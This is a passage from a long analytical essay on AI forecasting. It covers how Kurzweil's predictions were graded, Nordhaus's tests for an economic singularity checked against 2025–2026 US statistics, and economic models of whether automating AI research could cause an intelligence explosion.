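| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% (including "essentially correct") | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Armstrong concluded from the first round that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The judgment about his self-assessment seems well supported. Volunteers may have missed some obscure products that Kurzweil knew about, but they would have to have missed a great many to account for a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

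The first half is harder to establish, because nobody graded a comparison set. Some of the statements were bold and others were nearly certain. For example, Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would have intelligent guidance systems, but that most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the long-distance claim false and the local one true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50 per cent. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

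Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did much worse. Half of the volunteers' assessments were outright "false", and the volunteers unanimously rated five predictions false, all about virtual reality or images projected into the eye. They rated his prediction that an underclass would still exist as the most accurate. Kurzweil also expected life expectancy to exceed one hundred by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79.

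Armstrong told his graders to judge the world of 2019 and ignore later changes. Kurzweil had forecast that most classes and meetings would move online, and in many countries they had by the spring of 2020, but because of a pandemic. A reader of the first grading noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had aged better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps arrived a few years later than he forecast, while computers built from carbon nanotubes did not arrive.

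### Clothing and keyboards

Graders could disagree about a prediction even when they looked at the same facts. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. A critic marked this false. Kurzweil marked it correct, pointing to phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. He was therefore counting a computer carried in a pocket as embedded in clothing. He added, correctly, that "commonly" doesn't mean most computers, but he gave no figure that would have made the prediction wrong.

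Kurzweil's other prediction was that most portable computers would not have keyboards. This is false of laptops but true if cameras, phones and music players count as portable computers. The original passage gives some support to the wider meaning, since it describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. But Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction that people would mainly use portable computers, and his evidence was that laptops, which had keyboards, had begun to outsell desktops in 2008. The wider meaning might make both predictions correct, but a reader in 1999 needed to know which meaning applied, and Kurzweil specified it only after the outcome was known.

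### The 2029 forecast at the end of 2026

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Both men contributed to the stake, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. This is Kurzweil's best-specified forecast, because the two men negotiated detailed rules, including two-hour interviews. In 2010 he said that if a machine passed in 2033 he would lose the bet, but his vision would still be essentially correct. That allowance favors him, but he stated it nearly twenty years before the deadline.

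With three years left, the forecast looks good. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. A five-minute test is much easier to pass than a two-hour one, but AI systems have improved greatly since. The broader forecast is less secure, because "everything that any human being can do" includes physical work, and robots are still far behind people at most of it.

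Kurzweil was much less accurate about how AI would be built. Developers trained large neural networks, which borrow only loosely from biology, on enormous amounts of text, without first completing a model of the brain. He deserves some credit, since the 2001 essay also proposed having computers read "all of the world's literature", which is close to what happened. If a machine wins him the bet, that will support his long-held view that cheap computing would make capable AI possible, but it will provide little evidence about the milestone chart or his 2045 forecast.

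### The wider record of AI predictions

For most of the time since 2005, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was much earlier than experts expected. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises several surveys. In one that drew on AI conferences and the field's most cited authors, the median dates for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group. In another, 352 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2061 for AI that does every task better than human workers. At the end of 2026, Kurzweil's date looks like a better guess than 2061.

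One correct date would not show that people can forecast AI in general. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's 1999 book among its five case studies, alongside the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. An earlier paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a collection of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave usable dates for human-level AI, and those dates varied widely.

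Armstrong and Sotala (2012) became known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The finding therefore gives no reason to ignore experts, although correcting it does not show that their dates are reliable.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that forecasters tend to place a hoped-for technology at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetime. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Kelly later generalised her finding to other hoped-for technologies as the Maes-Garreau law,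 named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

Maes had looked at only a small group of people she knew about, and the pattern did not hold up in the larger collection. Many forecasters there put human-level AI well before the end of their expected lives, and many others put it well after. Kurzweil's own case is mixed. He was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, but he would be 97 in 2045, so he would probably need some of the medical advances he predicts to see his singularity.

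## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Kurzweil had no unit for measuring progress in general, but economists can measure part of it using the figures that governments regularly publish for output, productivity and income. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) uses such figures to turn the idea of a singularity into statements that anyone can check. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, first circulated the paper in 2015, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version (Nordhaus, 2021). He released his data and code so that others can rerun the tests.

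Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point past which improvements in information technology make economic growth keep accelerating. He set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in under four years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) used 30 per cent a year for world output. Both numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but either would be a clear break from the past 150 years, in which income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate.

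### Why cheap computing is not enough

Nordhaus accepted the trend that Kurzweil relied on, estimating that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But production also needs workers, energy and materials, and consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their iPhones. The effect on the whole economy therefore depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs and goods.

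Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 1.25 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. Suppose a firm spends half its budget on computing and half on labour, and the price of computing halves repeatedly while wages stay the same. The table shows how much of the budget goes to computing.

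| Elasticity | After one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 46% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 54% | 85% |

When the elasticity is below 1, the firm buys more computing, but the price of computing falls faster than its use rises, so computing becomes a trivial expense and labour limits production. When the elasticity is above 1, computing comes to take up most of the budget. After the price has halved only once, elasticities below, at and above 1 still give similar results.

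### The demand side and the supply side

Consumers could speed up growth by shifting their spending towards goods that are improving quickly. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria", the reverse of the cost disease that the economist William Baumol described, in which spending drifts towards services such as live music, where productivity hardly improves. But if productivity rises by 10 per cent a year in information goods and not at all elsewhere, total consumption can never grow faster than 10 per cent a year, even when people spend almost all their money on them.

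The approach to a singularity would also be slow. In Nordhaus's example, computers make up 2 per cent of consumer spending in 2000, their relative prices fall by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After a decade, their share is 2.6 per cent, close to the actual figure, and annual growth is 0.06 percentage points higher. At that pace, computers would take about 150 years to reach half of all spending.

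Nordhaus tested this route using data on 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories gained share as their prices fell, but they were too small to change the total.

The supply side has no such ceiling, because firms use capital to make more capital. Nordhaus assumes that firms invest a constant fraction s of output Y and that information capital K improves at a constant rate h. If the elasticity is above 1, capital gradually replaces labour, and once it does nearly all the work, output grows at a rate of

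h + s(Y/K)

Because each machine keeps getting better, Y/K also rises at the rate h, so the growth rate keeps rising. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the 2015 draft, Robin Hanson points out that growth accelerates here even though the rate of innovation is constant. The machines don't have to do any research. Like Kurzweil's equations, the model's equations give a double exponential, which is finite at every date.

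In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10 per cent a year, the number of workers is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises beyond the top of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, but the economy is growing even faster, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

### The six tests

The simulation implies that several published statistics should move before growth takes off. Nordhaus checked six of them for the United States. The second test uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the economy gets more out of the same inputs.

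| Test | Series | Result | Projected singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Inputs and income shares in US business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 | None |
| 2. Productivity growth rising | Total factor productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | None |
| 3. Capital's share of income rising | All income other than pay, 1948–2015 | Weakly positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
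| 4. Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output since 1960 | Negative: slowly falling | None |
| 5. Information capital a rising share of all capital | Value of computers, software and other intellectual property | Weakly positive | More than 100 years away |
| 6. Productivity accelerating outside information technology | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

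The dates come from extending the trends to 80 per cent, because in the simulation growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. Nordhaus called this a primitive exercise and concluded that the singularity "is not near".

The first test is the most important, but its result is the least informative. Nordhaus's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for 1948 to 2014 is slightly above 1 if he assumes that technology has favoured both equally, and well below 1 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. The data can't settle which assumption is right, and the two lead to opposite long-run predictions.

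The sixth test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three quarters of information technology. If statisticians underestimate the value of the computers an airline buys, the airline's measured productivity will jump because it will seem to produce more from the same inputs. He found no such general acceleration in productivity.

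The 2017 draft makes an arithmetic mistake about the quarter that consumers buy. Nordhaus put these purchases at about 2.5 per cent of GDP and supposed that statisticians missed improvements of 10 per cent a year. He calculated an error of 0.025 percentage points in total productivity growth, but multiplying the two figures gives 0.25 points. That is a quarter of the growth rate in his second test, so mismeasurement could matter more than he allowed, though it would still be far too small to amount to a singularity.

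Nordhaus changed the list of tests between versions of the paper. According to a forum summary of the published article, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the published list also includes whether capital goods are becoming very cheap and whether wage growth is accelerating. Outside computing, capital prices were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

### The tests on figures for 2025 and 2026

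Nordhaus hoped the tests would be used to track over time whether the economy was approaching a singularity. His data end in about 2015, before the current generation of AI, so the tests are due for an update with newer data.

The productivity slowdown that Nordhaus recorded seems to have ended, but growth has only returned to its long-run average. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 8 December, reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly growth is volatile, and the increase over the whole year was 2.4 per cent. Since late 2019 growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Output per hour also includes gains that come from workers having more equipment,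 which total factor productivity leaves out.

GDP growth has been just as uneven. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives annual rates of 0.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent for the second and 0.2 per cent for the fourth. Growth was 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) gives current estimates of about 2.9 per cent for the fourth. A singularity in Nordhaus's sense would need growth almost five times as fast as in the best of these quarters.

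Capital's share of income has moved further. Workers received 52.7 per cent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3 per cent for everyone else. Nordhaus's projection implies that capital's share was roughly 40 per cent in 2015 and would be about 45 per cent by now, so the current share is about two points higher than he projected, if the series are comparable. If it rose from today's level at his trend of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 per cent in about 2096 instead of 2100.

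The fall in labour's share is weaker support for Nordhaus's model than it looks, because under the model wages should be rising rapidly too. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent. Labour's share would also fall if firms gained market power or workers lost bargaining power, whether or not computers were replacing anyone.

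Investment has changed the most. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter and software at 9.6 per cent, while home building shrank. Total business investment grew by 12.7 per cent, much faster than output. If that continues, the ratio of capital to output should stop falling, which would reverse the result of the fourth test, and information capital's share should rise in the fifth.

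The fifth test concerns the accumulated stock of capital, which changes much more slowly than a year's purchases. But the projection of more than a century is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If information capital is 10 per cent of the total and its value grows by 20 per cent a year while the rest grows by 2 per cent, it would reach 80 per cent in about 22 years. Nobody knows whether firms could keep up that pace for two decades, particularly since computers wear out quickly and much of the spending only replaces old ones.

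An investment boom is also weak evidence of what AI can do for productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built, even if its computers never do anything useful. The sixth test would detect the benefits to other industries. A rough version of it looks at manufacturing, where output is comparatively easy to measure. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

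Nordhaus does not use employment as a test, because everyone keeps a job in his basic simulation. Total hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent over the year while output rose by 2.6 per cent. This is consistent with an economy growing almost entirely through productivity, but it doesn't show machines replacing workers on a large scale. In a variant of the model, one group of workers competes directly with machines and loses its place in the labour market. Nordhaus compares them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and whose skill became worthless when adding machines arrived.

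### Whether the statistics would show it in time

National accounts are published after the period they cover, and statisticians later revise them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), then raised it to 4.3 per cent four weeks later in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth for the same quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent. If AI transformed the economy within a year, the tests might not confirm it until everyone had noticed.

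Nordhaus would probably answer that his model gives plenty of warning. He writes in the introduction to the 2021 article that the tests can give "early warning signs", and shares of income and capital have to shift a long way before growth takes off. Even late in his simulation, capital accumulation's contribution to growth takes about seven years to double, so statistics that arrive a few months late, with errors of a percentage point, are good enough to track it.

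The answer works only for a singularity as slow as the one in the model. Nordhaus assumed that capital improves at a fixed rate of 10 per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion that rate would jump, and there might be no sign of it in earlier income figures. His projections assume that the trends of recent decades continue, which believers in a sudden explosion deny. A participant in the forum discussion complained that the paper relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data, whereas Roodman's model covers 12,000 years.

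The tests can still count against claims that fast change has already transformed the economy. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why output per hour grew by only 2.4 per cent last year.

### Bottlenecks

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, and that automation would not greatly accelerate productivity. Nordhaus thought these two predictions were incompatible. A weaker version of the pair describes 2026 quite well, since AI has become extremely capable at some kinds of work while growth is ordinary. One explanation from recent growth economics is that the tasks that have improved least hold back overall growth.

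Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works this out for research, where tasks depend heavily on one another. The main case uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. If machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research costs and become infinitely productive, the rate of progress rises by a factor of only 2.25. If AI can do just half of that third, and the other half is things like telescopes and buildings, progress speeds up by 44 per cent.

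The same formula can describe the whole economy. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 30 per cent of the economy's production costs, the elasticity between tasks is again 0.5, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Making the AI's tasks ten times cheaper raises total output by 58 per cent. Making them a thousand times cheaper doubles it, and making them free adds only another 2 per cent or so. Spread over twenty years, the doubling would add about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but still far below Nordhaus's threshold.

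Once AI is very good at a task, further improvement at it adds little to total output. A model that proves theorems nobody could prove before is strong evidence about AI's abilities, but mathematics is a tiny part of the economy's costs. In the formula, output depends much more on the share of costs made up by tasks that AI does well. If tasks making up 50 per cent of costs became free, output would rise fourfold. At 80 per cent it would rise 25-fold, and at 90 per cent a hundredfold.

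The reliability of these numbers depends mainly on the elasticity. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.5, making 30 per cent of costs free would quadruple output, and if it were 1 or more, there would be no upper limit. Jones takes the figure of 0.5 from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found roughly that value in the typical field. But the study measured how research output varied with the people on a team, not with the machines, and its result may not apply to hospitals and building sites. Jones also observes that a computer now does in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

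This elasticity also differs from the one in Nordhaus's first test, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital overall. Jones's measures how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. When AI learns to do a task that only people could do, capital becomes a better substitute for labour, even if the tasks depend on one another as much as ever. Estimates from 1948 to 2014 are therefore weak evidence of what Nordhaus's elasticity would be in an economy with capable AI.

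Bottlenecks may also move. Nordhaus notes that an airline doubles its pilots' productivity by cutting the cockpit crew from two to one, and makes it infinite by removing the last pilot. Automating the last human task in a process is therefore worth far more than automating the first. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, however, model a race between automation and people who keep inventing new tasks that machines can't yet do. Nordhaus thought superintelligent machines would win that race because they would take over the work of automating tasks.

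Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet taken over most of the economy's tasks, but it is poor evidence of how capable AI is at the tasks it does, or of what happens if it spreads to the rest. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, extending AI from tasks that make up 80 per cent of costs to tasks that make up 90 per cent multiplies output by four, as much as the first 50 per cent did.

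## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Nordhaus's model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement, but other researchers have modelled that feedback directly. In their models, whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion holds depends on a few quantities that people could in principle measure.

### The feedback equation

Most of these models start from an equation for research that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995:

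dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much research work a given set of computers can do with it. E is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour, which is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a team of constant size, A grows by the same percentage every year if β is 0, while if β is 1 that percentage halves each time A doubles.

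While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it and the stock of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c = δk^λ. Any power above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date, so the equation blows up if λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this as a condition on the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but here it always means λ/β.

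The ratio r compares the research labour gained from each improvement with the labour required for the next. To keep A growing at a steady percentage rate, research labour must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) every time A doubles. If r is 1.39, that means 65 per cent more labour. Doubling A supplies 100 per cent more, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, steady growth requires 138 per cent more labour per doubling, which is more than the doubling supplies, so growth slows.

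Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds hardware constant in this way and argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ord points out that the equation really describes a labour explosion, because A measures how many researchers the computers can run, not how clever those researchers are. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

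### Chan and colleagues' estimates

The most prominent recent use of the equation is in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Alan Chan and 21 coauthors published in September 2026. The coauthors include deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Chan and colleagues argue that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more.

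*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the paper's supplementary material, gives their central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The figures rest on historical data about how much research effort went into AI software and how much the software improved. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every year and efficiency tripled, r would be log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (董, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the central estimates for three subfields of AI at about 1.2 to 1.9.

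These numbers are uncertain. Li and colleagues quote one estimate from the paper with a 90 per cent interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094, which includes both an explosion and a slowdown. The central value of λ is also surprising. Ord and other modellers assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way, whereas 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and there would be no blow-up. Changing only one estimate is not quite fair if both come from the same data, but it shows how much the blow-up depends on an unusual value of λ.

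The date is just as sensitive. The table keeps β at 1.01 and assumes that software efficiency initially grows fast enough to double every 4.5 months.

| Returns ratio r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Blow-up after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21% longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 10.7 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 32 months |
| 1.386 (central estimate) | 24% shorter | 16.7 months |
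| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 7.1 months |
| 2.094 | 54% shorter | 5.9 months |

To work out what such uncertainty implies for the date, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the interval for r, which gave a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If r does exceed 1, the median date was 17.3 months away, but there was a 15 per cent chance that the date was more than five years away and a 7 per cent chance that it was more than ten. The average waiting time was infinite, even though they counted only cases that blow up, because values of r barely above 1 put the date almost arbitrarily far off.

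Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress in finite time as the point at which the model breaks down, not as a prediction, and they note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. They use the model to derive a tenfold acceleration. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. Calculated this way, progress becomes infinite at 19 months instead of 16.7, because growth speeds up only between doublings.

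Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient as at the start. The forecast of a tenfold acceleration therefore requires r to stay near 1.39 throughout a roughly 500-fold improvement that nobody has yet observed. Predicting an infinity would require a much stronger assumption, but this is still an extrapolation.

### Money, hardware and tasks that AI can't do

The basic equation includes only one feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps people and machines design better chips, better chips run more software, and so on. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, as it did in Solomonoff's equations. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome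 diminishing returns.

A network can explode even when none of its parts would on its own. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the supply of artificial researchers is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. The two returns ratios then add up. If r is 0.8 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither can explode alone, but together they can because their sum, 1.2, is greater than 1.

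Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation, which they describe as simple, to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The simulation takes full automation of software research as an input, so it does not forecast when that will happen. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

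*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines that speed. The basic equation treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does per unit of computing on those tasks.

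In this model, an explosion with a fixed amount of computing power requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers across more and more tasks, so they get less done on each.

The first limit is the kind of bottleneck that Jones (2025) described. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, AI that can do half of the tasks can raise research output to at most 6 times what people achieve alone, even with unlimited computing. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. Because the ceiling rises so steeply as AI can do more tasks, Tadepalli expects it to matter less than the supply of computing.

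The condition for an explosion is that two returns ratios both exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the number of times the supply of artificial labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability ratio is the same measure for the ceiling. Tadepalli estimated the capability ratio from the growth of AI time horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from assumptions about how long research tasks take people. The estimates of the efficiency ratio come from earlier studies.

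| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli drew values at random from these uncertainties, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. That figure is not quite the probability of an explosion in the real world, because the model assumes that returns stay constant at every level of technology. It also covers only the computing that runs artificial researchers, not the computing they would need for experiments or for training new models.

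The simulation is more useful for showing what people most need to find out, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. But existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

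### Ho and Whitfill's case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill supplied some of the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use. They do not think more analysis of old data will settle the question. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on it. They argue that the evidence on this is shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

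Ho and Whitfill first criticize the measures of research effort. Counting the papers in a field such as computer vision leaves out ideas that came from other fields, and counting one company's staff and computers leaves out what it learned from others' published work. If true effort grew faster than measured effort, the estimate of r is too high. Measures of output are also weak, because they rely on average rates of improvement over long periods. They also doubt that Jones's equation is the right model, since AI researchers need computing for experiments as well as labour.

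Historical data have not resolved this last problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of a standard production equation to figures on labour and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version implied that researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing, and the other that they could hardly do so at all. If the second version is right, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

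A company could estimate the equation's parameters by experiment. To estimate λ, it could give groups of AI agents of different sizes the same starting software and the same computers. If four times as many agents made progress three times as fast, λ would be about 0.8. To estimate β, it could keep a group's size fixed over many rounds of improvement and record how the gains shrink. A third experiment could keep the researchers the same and vary how much computing they have for tests, which would show whether Whitfill and Wu's first or second version is more accurate.

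AI agents have an advantage over people as experimental subjects because a company can start identical copies on the same problem as often as it likes, whereas human researchers remember their last attempt. The main weakness of these experiments is that a method that speeds up the training of a small model may do little for a large one, and only a few companies could afford to repeat the experiment on large models.

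### Generation time

In the feedback equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this results from choosing a power law, not from feedback itself. The counterexample, dA/dt = A log A, produces a double exponential like Kurzweil's and, like the similar equation in Sandberg's survey, never reaches infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, AI research could follow this equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other's work.

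Rising growth rates are not a sign of an approaching singularity. Ord imagines a measure of AI, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After two years it would be about three trillion times its starting value, but still finite.

This counterexample matters little on its own, since a slight change to the formula brings the infinity back. Ord's more important point is that feedback takes time, because each AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can work on the next. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

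Suppose every generation takes the same time and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. A is still finite at any date, because only finitely many generations have passed and each added a finite amount. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per generation, it would reach infinity halfway through the first generation.

A singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. As with doubling times, halving at each step is fast enough, but a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year is not. Even a fixed improvement per generation produces a singularity if generation time shrinks fast enough, but no improvement is large enough if it doesn't. Doubling time can't be used in place of generation time, because in the example that starts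 from 2, doubling time falls towards zero while generation time stays constant.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They added a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, and proved that there is then no blow-up for any value of r. Progress would still be fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one about half a year later.

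Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can reduce generation times to nearly zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Ord finds it plausible that progress will speed up as machines take over from people, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. The feedback equation could fit the first part of this path well.

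This makes measurements hard to interpret. Whether A blows up depends on how its growth responds to A at every level up to infinity, and nobody can observe more than a limited range. In Chan and colleagues' equation, a 1 per cent rise in A makes A grow 1.39 per cent faster in absolute terms. The same is true in the equation with A log A when A is about 13, so a measurement there cannot be used to tell the equations apart. By the time A reaches 130, the figure for the A log A equation has fallen to about 1.2 per cent, but noisy data could easily hide the difference. Returns that are too low for an explosion today could also rise later, so low measured returns do not rule one out. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, but not as confirmation.

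An AI system's time horizon would become infinite if it never failed at the kind of task in the test, however long the task. Ord notes that such a system might still be poor at learning new skills or at being creative, which the test doesn't cover.

### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues asked only how quickly someone could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each one multiplies A by the same factor. The average rate of arrival is constant under steady growth but rises with A under accelerating growth. The accelerating case uses Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ and β and the 4.5-month starting pace.

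The analysis assumes the best case for the observer, who sees each improvement when it arrives, knows when the process began and how fast improvements came at first, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. The observer must choose between the two accounts after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The table shows when this becomes possible if growth is accelerating.

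| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average time of decision | Average time left until blow-up | Range for time left (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
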